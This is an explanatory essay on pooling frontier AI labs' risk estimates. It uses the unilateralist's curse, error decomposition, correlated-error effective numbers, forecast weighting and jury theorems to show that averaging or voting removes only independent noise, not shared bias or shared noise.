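# Why pooling AI labs' risk estimates removes only part of their error

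## What pooling is meant to fix, and the three kinds of error in a risk estimate

A handful of companies, called labs here, develop the most capable AI models. Each lab estimates how dangerous its next step would be and decides for itself whether the danger is low enough to go ahead. Some of these steps are irreversible. For example, once a lab has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, nobody can take them back. Pooling means combining several estimates of the same risk into one figure by a fixed rule, such as the mean, the median or a vote. If the labs pooled their estimates and acted on the result, they would remove the errors that only one lab makes but not the errors they all share.

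Anthropic wants AI labs, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin building their own successors, as Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (2026). Such coordination presumably requires some shared view of how dangerous that step would be. Without one, each lab decides separately whether to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) of a "sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI.

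### The unilateralist's curse

When labs decide separately, they go wrong in a predictable way, even if every lab is competent and means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named the problem. In one of its examples, each of twenty nations can cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, which lowers the temperature for everybody. The outcome depends on the most favourable estimate, and the more estimates there are, the further that one tends to lie above the truth. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who overrated the goods.

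The model behind this is short. There are N agents and an initiative with a true value V*, which is negative if the initiative does harm. Nobody knows V*. Each agent sees V* plus a random error d, and acts if the sum comes out positive. Write F(x) for the chance that an error is no larger than x. When V* is negative, an agent correctly holds back if its error is no larger than −V*, which has probability F(−V*). The errors are independent, so all N agents hold back with probability F(−V*)^N. The chance that at least one of them takes the wrong step is therefore

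1 − F(−V*)^N

Bostrom and colleagues model five agents whose errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If an initiative has V* = −1, its harm is as large as a typical error. Each agent would wrongly go ahead only 16% of the time, so none of them is reckless. But the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50% with four agents, 58% with five, and 82% with ten.

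Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. Agents can share their data and reasoning before anyone acts, although well-informed people often still disagree, and sometimes sharing the information is itself the dangerous act. Agents who cannot communicate can each ask what the initiative would be worth if everyone else had judged it worse, and proceed only if it still looks good. In the paper's worked example, where true values also follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each agent should act only on an estimate above 0.54 if there are two agents, or above 1 if there are four. With V* = −1, the threshold of 1 cuts the chance that at least one of four agents wrongly acts from about 50% to about 9%. Agents can also keep their own opinions but let a law, an institution, or a majority vote among those able to act decide what they do.

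A majority vote is a pooling rule, and it does very well in this model. When five agents face V* = −1 and each acts alone, at least one takes the wrong step 58% of the time. A majority votes for that step about 3% of the time. If the agents average their estimates and act on the average, they take it about 1% of the time. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), notes that the average is the best joint estimate the agents can make in this setting.

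In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Stuart Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks that institutions already deal with much of the problem in practice. For example, a researcher whose software finds a promising malaria molecule, with a warning about side effects, should almost certainly pass it on, because the later stages of drug development exist to catch side effects. Armstrong thinks the curse matters where no such protection exists, as with tail risks (small chances of extreme harm), under-regulated areas and new technologies. He said future AI was all three. He also described how virologists relied on internal reviews, and on reviewers with closely aligned priorities, to defend experiments that make flu viruses more dangerous. This matters for pooling because a second opinion from someone with the same priorities may well contain the same mistake.

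### What the remedies assume

The 3% and the 1% rest on two assumptions. The first is that the agents' errors are independent, so knowing one agent's error doesn't help you predict another's. The second is that the errors centre on the truth, so agents are too pessimistic as often as they are too optimistic.

Suppose instead that every agent rates the initiative 1 point too high, on top of its random error. A step worth −1 now looks, on average, as if it were worth 0. Each agent gets it wrong half the time. So does the majority vote, and so does the average, with fifty-one agents as much as with five. Or suppose that the errors do centre on the truth but all five agents make the identical error. They then behave like one agent, with a 16% chance of a wrong step whether they vote or not. (In that case there is no curse to lift, either.)

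Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this briefly. They write that a vote will tend to reduce systematic bias, "provided that individual biases are at least partially independent of one another". In a note to the 2013 working paper, they say that optimism bias raises the risk of a wrong step, even with a single agent, but they set it aside as unrelated to the curse. In other notes, they grant that real agents probably have overlapping information, which would make the model far more complicated, and that majority voting can tolerate some correlation between votes. Setting optimism aside was reasonable, because they wanted to isolate a problem that arises even among unbiased altruists. But labs could fully adopt their remedy for the curse and still be too optimistic.

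This is a particular worry with AI labs because they gain from proceeding, whereas the agents in the model care only about the common good. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that a race to the bottom, driven by commercial incentives, can make AI's risks more acute. If the same incentives also bias the labs' estimates, they presumably push all of them in one direction.

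The result of a vote also depends on who gets one. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some agents can't take a step only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and never developed the means. A vote limited to agents who can take the step therefore leans towards those who liked the idea from the start. This might apply to AI, because someone who thought frontier models too dangerous to build is unlikely to be running a company that builds them.

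### Truth plus three errors

Errors that labs share and errors that they don't call for different treatment, so it helps to write them separately:

estimate = truth + shared bias + shared noise + own noise

In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein imagine five friends who each fire one shot from the same rifle. Their hands are unsteady, so the shots scatter. This scatter is own noise, random error in each shot that is unrelated to anybody else's. If the rifle's sight is bent, every shot also lands off to the same side, week after week, which is shared bias. Their example has no wind, but if a gust crossed the range just as all five fired, it would add shared noise. The gust would carry every shot to the left today and might carry them all to the right tomorrow, so this error would average zero over many days.

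A lab's own noise might come from one team's unlucky choice of test questions. Shared noise might come from a public benchmark that all the labs rely on and that happens to mislead this time. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024), a paper on combining one-off forecasts, notes that errors from shared information do not shrink as the crowd grows. Shared optimism is a shared bias towards underestimating the risk, so it has a minus sign in the equation.

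Car speedometers have a shared bias by law. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 39* (2025), a speedometer may never show less than the true speed, and at the test speeds it may show up to 10% plus 4 km/h more. At a true 80 km/h, the dial can read anything from 80 to 92. If five drivers in a convoy averaged their readings, they would get a steadier number, but it would probably still be too high. A driver who knows the rule can allow for this bias, but nobody has published a rule that gives the direction and limits of the labs' bias.

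The four terms add up on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1−p)). It is 0 for a probability of 50%, −2.2 for 10%, −4.6 for 1% and −6.9 for 0.1%. The scale suits small risks. A lab that puts a 1% risk at 0.1% is off by a factor of ten, which is only 0.9 percentage points but 2.3 in log-odds. Adding an error in log-odds also never produces a probability below 0 or above 1. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) also uses this scale, treating experts' log-odds as normally distributed, with a bias term and errors that can be correlated.

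The scale also affects averages. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) studied forecasts from geopolitical tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Averaging the raw probabilities pulled the result towards 50%, since noise in a small probability mostly pushes it up. Averaging on the probit scale, which stretches probabilities much as log-odds do, largely avoided this. Those questions closed within 180 days and are weak evidence about one-in-a-thousand catastrophes. The choice of scale matters a good deal for low risks. If three labs report 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the raw average is 3.7% and the log-odds average is 1.0%. Anyone who suspects that the most worried lab is right might reasonably prefer the raw average.

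In a numerical example of the model, the true risk is 10%, a log-odds of −2.2. The labs share an optimism of −0.7, which roughly halves the odds, and the shared noise happens to be +0.3. One lab's own noise is −0.4, so its estimate is −2.2 − 0.7 + 0.3 − 0.4 = −3.0, and it reports a risk of 4.7%. Another lab's own noise is +0.5, so its estimate is −2.1, and it reports 10.9%, which is nearly right by chance. Averaging the log-odds over a great many labs cancels their own noise but leaves their common error of −0.4, so the pooled estimate is −2.6, or 6.9%.

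Even someone who knew the true risk could not tell from this one occasion how much of the −0.4 is standing optimism and how much is shared noise. It could be an optimism of −0.4 with no shared noise, an optimism of −0.7 with shared noise of +0.3, or no optimism with shared noise of −0.4. Both terms move every lab's estimate by the same amount, so the reports look the same in each case.

The JCGM (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology), which publishes the standard vocabulary of measurement, calls an error systematic if it stays constant or changes predictably when you repeat the measurement, and random if it changes unpredictably. Shared noise can look like either, depending on what you repeat. It stays constant, just like a bias, when you ask more labs about the same step, but varies when you ask the same labs about many different steps. If the true risk were 10% every time, the shared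 noise would average out over a long run of steps, and the pooled estimates would average −2.9 in log-odds, or 5.2%. Anyone who had learned the true risks by then could see the optimism of −0.7, but irreversible steps don't come in long runs.

Statisticians measure the overall error of an estimate by its mean squared error, which is the squared distance between estimate and truth, averaged over many occasions. In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman gives the formula as bias squared plus noise squared, where noise squared is the variance. A kitchen scale that reads 3 grams heavy on average and scatters by 4 grams has a mean squared error of 9 + 16 = 25, which amounts to a typical miss of 5 grams. For a lab, the sum has three parts: the square of the shared bias, the variance of the shared noise, and the variance of the lab's own noise. Squaring treats estimates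 that are too high and too low alike, which is a drawback when the estimate is for a step nobody can reverse.

Averaging cancels only own noise, the random error that an estimate doesn't share with the others. Satopää and colleagues could check something close to this on real forecasts, because they knew the outcomes. They used the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened. Averaging the raw probabilities of untrained forecasters thirty days before an event resolved improved the score by 0.07 through lower noise. It also worsened the score by 0.02, partly by pulling forecasts towards 50% and partly by losing information. Averaging on the probit scale didn't change the forecasters' own bias. Crowds of up to 75 people reduced the noise slightly further but didn't reduce the bias. *Partial Information Framework*, a 2015 paper on combining forecasts,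 recommends removing any bias before combining the estimates. For AI labs, removing the bias is the hard part. How much random error remains after combining depends on how much of their noise the labs share.

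## Five labs with correlated errors: a worked calculation

Suppose n labs estimate the same risk, and the random part of each lab's error has variance σ². Let ρ be the fraction of that variance that comes from noise all the labs share. The shared noise then has variance ρσ², and each lab's own noise has variance (1−ρ)σ². The correlation between any two labs' errors is also ρ, because only the shared noise makes their errors move together.

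### What averaging leaves behind

Averaging does nothing to the shared noise, because the mean of n copies of a number is that same number. The labs' own noises are independent, so their sum has variance n(1−ρ)σ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves (1−ρ)σ²/n. The random error in the average therefore has variance

σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/n]

Adding labs shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged, so the variance never drops below ρσ², the variance floor.

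You can also turn this into a head count. The average of m labs with independent errors has variance σ²/m. Setting that equal to the expression above and solving for m gives the effective number of labs:

n/(1 + (n−1)ρ)

This number rises with n but can't exceed 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.5, the limit is 2, so even an unlimited number of labs whose errors have this correlation is no better than two labs with independent errors.

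| Error correlation ρ | Effective number, 5 labs | Effective number, 10 labs | Ceiling, 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, modeled experts whose errors depend on each other and found the combined forecast "quite sensitive" to how strong that dependence is. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, then worked out how many independent sources a set of dependent ones is worth, and called the upper bounds "remarkably low". The formula above is their result for equally correlated errors, and Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* restates it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies the same reasoning to panels of language models that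 judge other models' answers.

Clemen and Winkler also found that the value of adding another source can fall very quickly. At ρ = 0.5, adding a second lab raises the effective number of independent labs from 1 to 1.33, but adding a fifth raises it only from 1.60 to 1.67.

Adding someone who makes different mistakes helps much more than adding another similar lab. Suppose the five labs with ρ = 0.5 are joined by one outsider who is no more accurate than a lab but whose errors are uncorrelated with theirs. A plain average of the six estimates has an effective number of 2.25, whereas adding any number of labs like the first five could not raise it above 2. Broomell and Budescu credit the psychologist Robin Hogarth with the general point, made in 1978, that adding experts who lower the group's average correlation helps more than adding the most accurate ones.

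### Shared evidence as a source of correlation

Labs' errors can correlate because the labs have seen some of the same information, even if they don't copy each other. Robert Clemen studied this kind of dependence among experts in *Combining Overlapping Information*.

Suppose each of five labs bases its estimate on ten tests and reports the average result. Five of the tests are public, so every lab has the same results from them, and the other five are the lab's own. Each result has an independent random error with variance s², so a lab's estimate has an error variance of s²/10. Any two labs have five results in common, each with a weight of one tenth, so the covariance of their errors is 5 × s²/100, or s²/20. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation, ρ, of 0.5. In this model, ρ is the fraction of a lab's evidence that the other labs also have.

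Together, the five labs hold 30 different test results, 5 public and 25 private. But the average of their estimates is only as precise as an average of about 17 results, because it counts the public results too heavily, giving each one a weight of 1/10 and each private one a weight of 1/50. Even with an unlimited number of labs, it would never be more precise than an average of 20 results.

In this case the floor comes from averaging the labs' conclusions, not from a limit on what the labs jointly know. Someone with the labs' raw results could count each one once and get the full value of all 30. Someone who knew only the labs' estimates and the public result could do equally well by taking five thirds of the labs' average and subtracting two thirds of the public result. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) proves more generally that weighted averages of forecasts don't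 use the forecasters' information efficiently, and mentions double counting of shared information as one suggested reason.

Sharing raw results wouldn't correct a flaw common to all the tests. If all 30 measure the wrong thing, counting each one once still gives the wrong answer.

Talking beforehand can also make estimates more alike. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) gives the example of professional forecasters who discuss their projections before reporting to a policy institution. Each forecast then includes some of what the others knew. This may well improve each forecast, but anyone who treats the forecasts as independent will be too confident in their average. The same would apply to labs that shared data and reasoning, as Bostrom and colleagues recommend, and then voted.

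Even labs with different philosophies may not read the same evidence differently enough to break the correlation. In Broomell and Budescu's model, several experts see the same cues (pieces of information such as test scores), weigh them in their own ways and add some random error. How far the experts agreed usually depended more on the correlation between the cues than on whether they weighed the cues alike. If the cues mostly rise and fall together, favouring different ones makes little difference to an expert's estimate.

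They also tried this on sixteen fantasy-baseball players, split into four groups, who judged the worth of unnamed players from four or five statistics. Their judgments correlated at 0.88 in the group whose statistics overlapped most (an average correlation of 0.74) and at 0.61 in the group whose statistics overlapped least (0.27). The model correctly ranked the four groups by how much their judgments correlated, and was off by at most 0.08. The experiment was small, and one group judged pitchers while the others judged batters, but even the people with the most varied evidence agreed a good deal.

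### Correlations that people have measured

Broomell and Budescu list correlations from earlier studies. In one, thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* used the same five facts to forecast how many advertising pages the magazine would sell, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

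The formula needs the correlation between errors, so not all such numbers can go straight into it. The *Time* figure, for example, is a correlation between forecasts. Good forecasters agree partly because they all track the truth, so this figure may overstate the correlation between their errors.

Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, examined errors directly, using 28 panels in which Delft University of Technology had asked experts questions with known answers. They recorded whether each expert's middle estimate was above or below the truth, then correlated these records between experts. The average correlation was 0.55 among eight experts on how material from a nuclear accident disperses, and 0.32 among five property investment managers forecasting office rents. If the sizes of their errors correlate about as much as the directions, the eight nuclear experts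 are equivalent to fewer than two independent experts, and the five managers to about 2.2.

On eight of the 23 questions, all eight experts on the nuclear panel underestimated the true value. If each expert had underestimated just as often but independently of the others, they would be expected to all do so on fewer than one of the 23 questions. Each expert also underestimated more often than they overestimated, so the panel seems to have had some shared bias as well as correlated noise.

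Kallen and Cooke could reject independence in only about half of the panels, and they thought many people would have expected more dependence than that. But the panels that looked dependent also tended to have the most questions with known answers, so the tests on the other panels may have been too weak to detect dependence.

Wilson (2017), in *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, examined all the studies in the Delft database and found that correlation between experts was common. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Wilson as finding correlations of 0.67 or higher in 93% of the studies tested. In its own panel of only three experts, one pair's errors had a correlation of 0.68, another's had a correlation of −0.63, and the third's were almost uncorrelated. Negative correlation helps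 an average because one expert's overestimate tends to offset the other's underestimate.

None of these figures is about AI labs. The examples below use ρ = 0.5, which is close to the nuclear panel's figure and below most of the others.

### Adding the bias

We now assume that the labs also share an optimistic bias. Base-10 logarithms are easier to read here than the natural ones used earlier, because a difference of 1 in log-odds is then a factor of ten in the odds. We set the standard deviation of each lab's random error to σ = 0.5, so a typical random error multiplies or divides the odds by about three. The shared optimism divides the odds by five, which is a bias of −0.7 in log-odds.

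One lab's mean squared error is 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74, so its typical miss is 0.86. Averaging five labs reduces the variance to 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.5/5) = 0.15, which brings the mean squared error to 0.64 and the typical miss to 0.80. Averaging an unlimited number of labs would reduce the typical miss to 0.78.

| Labs in the average | Typical miss: no bias, ρ = 0 | No bias, ρ = 0.5 | Optimism of 0.7, ρ = 0.5 |
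|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.35 | 0.78 |

Without bias or correlation, pooling five labs' estimates would cut the typical miss from 0.50 to 0.22. With both, pooling cuts it by about 7%. One lab's mean squared error of 0.74 consists of 0.49 from bias, 0.125 from noise shared with the other labs, and 0.125 from its own noise. Pooling five labs removes four fifths of the own noise, or 0.10. A single lab that halved its optimism, dividing the odds by 2.2 instead of 5, would have a typical miss of 0.61, much smaller than that of five pooled labs with their original optimism.

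If the true risk is 1%, the pooled estimate of five labs centres on 0.20%. About two-thirds of the time it falls between 0.08% and 0.49%, a range entirely below the true risk. Pooling makes the estimate slightly more accurate, but it raises the chance of underestimating the risk from about 92% for a single lab to about 96% for the average of five.

The pooled figure would also look much more accurate than it is. The five reports scatter around their own average by about 0.35, which reflects only the labs' own noise. Somebody who assumed independent, unbiased errors would divide this by the square root of five and expect a typical miss of 0.16, a fifth of the real one.

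### The effect on the decision

A large error in an estimate matters only if it changes what the labs do. The five agents in the model of the unilateralist's curse consider a step whose true value is −1, and their estimates have random errors of standard deviation 1. Errors are now measured on the scale of the step's value, so an optimism of 0.8 means that every agent rates the step 0.8 too high.

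| Random errors and shared optimism | One lab decides for everyone | Each of five decides, and one is enough | Five act on their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0, no optimism | 16% | 58% | 1.3% |
| ρ = 0.5, no optimism | 16% | 41% | 10% |
| ρ = 0.5, optimism of 0.8 | 42% | 77% | 40% |
| ρ = 0.5, optimism of 1.2 | 58% | 89% | 60% |

(The percentages are the chances of taking the harmful step.)

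Correlation makes pooling less useful in two ways. It raises the error rate of the average from 1.3% to 10%, because the five labs sometimes go wrong together. It also weakens the curse, lowering the risk of a wrong step from 58% to 41% when each lab decides for itself, because labs that think alike have fewer independent chances to make the mistake. Pooling still cuts that risk to about a quarter, from 41% to 10%.

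With an optimism of 0.8, the labs on average estimate the step's value at −0.2, and the pooled decision is wrong 40% of the time. This is still far better than the 77% that results when each lab decides for itself. But a single lab deciding for everyone would be wrong 42% of the time, so nearly all the benefit comes from replacing five decisions with one, rather than from combining five estimates.

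Once the optimism exceeds 1, a step worth −1 looks good on average, and adding labs makes the wrong decision more likely because averaging reduces the noise that sometimes leads a lab to reject the step. With an optimism of 1.2 and ρ = 0.5, the chance of a wrong step rises from 58% for one lab to 60% for five and 61% for an unlimited number. Independent errors make this worse. If ρ were 0, five labs would go wrong 67% of the time and fifty labs 92% of the time.

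### Weights that exploit the correlations

So far every lab has counted equally. Someone who knew the correlations could often do better by giving less weight to labs that add little to what the others report. Unequal weights would not help in the five-lab model, where all the errors have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation. *No-Regret Forecasting with Egalitarian Committees* (2021) notes that equal weights are the best choice under those conditions. But real labs would presumably differ in accuracy.

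Take two unbiased labs. Lab A's errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 in base-10 log-odds, and lab B's have one of 0.8. The best weight for B, from a formula that Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, trace to work by Bates and Granger in 1969, is

(σ_A² − ρσ_Aσ_B)/(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

and A gets the rest, so that the weights sum to one. B's weight turns negative as soon as ρ exceeds σ_A/σ_B, which is 0.5 here. At ρ = 0.8, B's weight is −1/3 and A's is 4/3. If A puts the odds of disaster at 1 in 100 and B puts them at 1 in 1,000, the best combined estimate is about 1 in 46, which is more worried than either lab.

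These weights make sense because B tends to make the same mistakes as A, only bigger. If B's estimate is well below A's, the most likely reason is that a shared error has lowered both, and B's by more. The truth is then probably above A's estimate, and the gap between the two estimates gives a rough idea of how far above. With these weights the typical error is 0.36, compared with 0.40 for A alone and 0.57 for a plain average.

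So correlation isn't always harmful, provided you know exactly how large it is. Suppose you guessed 0.8 when the true correlation was 0.3. The same weights would then give a typical error of 0.52, which is worse than ignoring B and slightly worse than the plain average. A wrong guess could therefore increase the error by more than a right guess would reduce it.

The best weights are even less stable when the labs are about equally accurate, as rival labs might be. Give A a standard deviation of 0.50 and B one of 0.55. B's best weight is then +0.19 if the correlation is 0.85, −0.38 if it is 0.95, and −1.44 if it is 0.98. At 0.95, using the best weights rather than A's estimate alone reduces the typical error only from 0.500 to 0.496. If B turned out to be the more accurate lab, the two weights would have to be swapped. Radchenko and colleagues also found that when two forecasts are highly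 correlated and similar in accuracy, tiny changes in the inputs produce large changes in the weights.

*Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared several ways of asking people to judge a correlation. Asking for it directly gave less variable answers than the other methods, and averaging the results of several methods could improve on that. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who has to guess the labs' correlations, but there are ten pairs among five labs, and in the example above the difference between 0.95 and 0.98 matters a lot.

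The usual alternative is to estimate the weights from a track record. *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts* states that weights designed to allow for accuracy and dependence tend to perform poorly in practice, and that their instability is an important reason. In *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) give the extra error from estimating the weight for two forecasters as the variance of the estimated weight multiplied by the variance of the difference between the forecasts. Equal weights avoid this error because they are not estimated.

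Radchenko and colleagues tested estimated weights on quarterly data from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, from late 1999 to 2018. The forecasts covered inflation, growth and unemployment, one and two years ahead. In five of the six cases, the estimated optimal weights did worse than equal weights. For inflation one year ahead, their mean squared error was nine times as large as that of equal weights. When negative weights were forbidden during the estimation, the estimated weights beat equal weights in all six cases, by between 2% and 30%. Using past errors carefully can therefore help, at least for forecasters with more than a decade of known outcomes, but labs estimating the risk of an irreversible step have no comparable record.

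Forbidding negative weights, however, forces the combined estimate to lie between the lowest and highest forecasts. In the same survey, the true growth rate fell outside that range in 83% of the periods at one year ahead. Even for unemployment, the easiest of the three to forecast, the figure was 37%. Negative weights can produce an estimate outside the range, but they are unstable.

The weights must sum to one, or the pool would distort estimates that were all correct. If every estimate has the same bias, the pooled estimate therefore has that bias too. For example, if labs A and B are both too optimistic by 0.7, the weights of 4/3 and −1/3 give a pooled estimate that is too optimistic by 0.7. But if B's bias were exactly twice A's, doubling A's estimate and subtracting B's would cancel the bias, though someone would first have to learn that ratio from known outcomes.

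Those outcomes also have to be the ones the forecasts will be judged on. Kim and colleagues studied forecasts of electricity demand in seven European zones, where a provisional figure comes out quickly and a settled one follows later. Methods that learned to correct the forecasts from the provisional figures all had the same bias when judged on the settled ones, and no weighted average with non-negative weights could remove it. Combining the corrected forecasts with the original improved accuracy in only four of the seven zones. When the methods learned from the settled figures, accuracy improved in all seven.

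Researchers disagree about how much modelling the correlations helps. Wilson found that methods that allowed for correlation gave better forecasts in studies where experts' errors were correlated. Kallen and Cooke tested a method that used the panel's average correlation. It scored far below equal weights on the nuclear panel and about the same as equal weights on the property panel. *Decoupled Copula Models* (Save, 2025) tested a newer method on 47 real expert studies and found that modelling the dependence between experts added little. Correcting the experts' systematic biases, including overconfidence, seemed to account for most of the improvement. That correction relied on test questions with known answers, and such studies often have fewer than fifteen.

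## Juries whose members err together

Labs could pool their judgments without exchanging numbers. Each would vote "safe" or "unsafe" on a proposed step, and all would follow the majority. The Marquis de Condorcet first worked out how likely the majority in such a vote is to be right in 1785.

### Condorcet's theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem concerns majority votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter is right with the same probability p, which is above one half (competence), and that the voters' errors are unrelated (independence). If both premises hold, the chance of a correct majority rises with the number of voters (taken as odd, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

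For five voters, the chance that at least three are right is

10p³(1−p)² + 5p⁴(1−p) + p⁵

If jurors err independently and each has a 60% chance of being right (a competence of 0.6), the majority is right 68% of the time in a jury of five, 85% in a jury of 25, and 98% in a jury of 101. The 3% error rate of a five-agent majority in the model of the unilateralist's curse also follows from Condorcet's jury theorem, with a competence of 0.84.

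Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate that if 100,000 independent voters each had a 0.51 chance of being right, the majority would be wrong in about one in eight billion elections. They take this as a sign that something is wrong with the premises, since real electorates are plainly fallible.

If competence is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. With a competence of 0.4, the majority is right 32% of the time with five voters, 15% with 25, and 2% with 101. A strong shared bias can lower competence this far. In the model of the curse, a shared optimism of 1.25 would leave each agent with a 40% chance of correctly rejecting a step worth −1.

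Labs could have this problem even if they were usually right. Suppose that three quarters of proposed steps are safe, and that each lab recognises 90% of safe steps but only 40% of unsafe ones because it leans towards "safe". Its average competence is 77.5%, well above one half. A majority of five such labs is right 82% of the time, but it recognises only 32% of the unsafe steps. The overall score improves because the majority almost never rejects a safe step, but that improvement matters little if the unsafe steps are irreversible. Dietrich and Spiekermann's survey chapter *Jury Theorems* gives a version of the theorem that rules this out by requiring competence above one half whichever answer is correct.

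Equal competence matters too. If one lab is right 90% of the time and four others 60% of the time, a majority of the five is right 79% of the time, so following the best lab alone would be more accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls unequal competence the main threat to the idea that larger groups decide better. It adds that people often don't know which members are more competent.

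### When the evidence misleads everyone

Votes cast in secret can still be dependent, because voters who never speak to one another may have read the same reports, learned the same methods, or sat in the same hot room. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government asking many economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The economists can't communicate, but they all see the same balance sheets, which make the banks look healthier than they are, so if one economist gets it wrong, the others probably do too.

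In a numerical example, the common evidence is sound with probability 0.8, and each voter is then right 70% of the time. With probability 0.2 it is misleading, and each voter is right only 20% of the time. In either case, the voters judge the evidence independently. Average competence is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6, the same as before.

A five-member jury is right 84% of the time when the evidence is sound and 6% of the time when it is misleading. Overall, it is right 68% of the time, the same as a jury of five independent voters. But a very large jury is almost always right when the evidence is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so its accuracy approaches but never passes 80%, the share of cases in which the evidence is sound.

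The correlation between any two voters in this example is small, at 0.17. A voter's chance of being right varies between 0.7 and 0.2, with a variance of 0.04. The correlation is that variance divided by the variance of a single right-or-wrong vote, which is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

### How much correlation a majority can bear

Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that a majority can be reliable even if its members' votes are correlated. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, state his result in terms of two quantities. The first, d, is the expected number of correct votes minus half the number of voters. The other, σ², is the variance of the number of correct votes, which grows with the covariance between each pair of voters. The majority is then right with a probability of at least

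d²/(σ² + d²)

This assumes that the voters are competent on average, but they may differ in competence and depend on each other in any way. The guarantee is weak because it must hold in all these cases. For five voters in the misleading-evidence example, d is 0.5 and σ² is 2, so the formula guarantees at least 11%, while the true figure is 68%.

This result is more useful for large juries. Rearranging it shows that when every member has the same competence p, the majority of a very large jury is at least as likely to be right as a single member if the average correlation is no more than (1 − 1/(2p))². This limit is 0.03 for a competence of 0.6, 0.14 for 0.8 and 0.20 for 0.9. A majority can still do at least as well as a single member above the limit, as it does in the misleading-evidence jury with a correlation of 0.17, but the average correlation alone doesn't guarantee that it will.

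Negative correlation between jurors' errors can make the majority more reliable. Arrhenius and Markström describe a jury in which a randomly chosen bare majority is right on every vote. In a jury of five, exactly three jurors are right each time, so each juror is right 60% of the time.

### The same correlation can have different effects

As Braha and de Aguiar recount in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), Serguei Kaniovski showed in 2010 that juries with the same competence and pairwise correlation can differ greatly in how often their majority is right, and he worked out the best and worst cases. His calculations assume equally competent voters.

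Jurors can also err together because they partly follow an opinion leader. In one such jury, the leader doesn't vote and is right 60% of the time. Each voter copies the leader with a probability of 41% and otherwise makes an independent judgment, which is also right 60% of the time. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge 2026) shows that if the leader is exactly as competent as the voters, the correlation between two voters is the square of the probability of copying, which here is 0.41², or about 0.17. This jury therefore has the same competence and correlation as the one with misleading evidence.

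| Voters | Independent | Sometimes misled by common evidence | Partly copying a leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 65% | 63% |
| 5 | 68% | 68% | 64% |
| 9 | 73% | 72% | 65% |
| 25 | 85% | 79% | 63% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% | 60% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% | 60% |

(The percentages are the chances that the majority is right.)

Adding voters to the leader's jury makes the majority more accurate up to nine voters and less accurate after that. When the leader is wrong, each voter is right only 36% of the time. In a small jury, enough voters may still think for themselves to outvote those who copy the leader. This almost never happens in a large jury, so the majority almost always votes with the leader.

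The two correlated juries differ in how often a shared error occurs. In one, misleading evidence turns up one time in five and fools most voters, while in the other the leader is wrong two times in five but sways fewer voters. Only the frequency matters for a large jury, because any shared error that pushes competence below one half produces a wrong majority. If the same is true of labs, knowing that their votes correlate at 0.17 would not help much in judging how reliable a large panel of them could be.

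### How strong can a leader be?

Boland, Proschan and Tong introduced the opinion-leader model in 1989. It assumes that every voter is equally likely to copy the leader and that the voters' own judgments are independent. A very large jury is almost certain to be right only if it can outvote a leader who is wrong. If each voter copies the leader with probability π and otherwise judges correctly with probability p, then a voter is right when the leader is wrong with probability p(1 − π). This exceeds one half if π is below 1 − 1/(2p), the threshold that Dietrich and Spiekermann give in their survey.

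With a competence of 0.6, the threshold is a copying probability of 17%. Karge's conversion makes that a correlation of 0.03, the same limit that Ladha's formula gives. The two limits match because a jury right at the threshold is the kind of worst case that Ladha's guarantee has to allow for.

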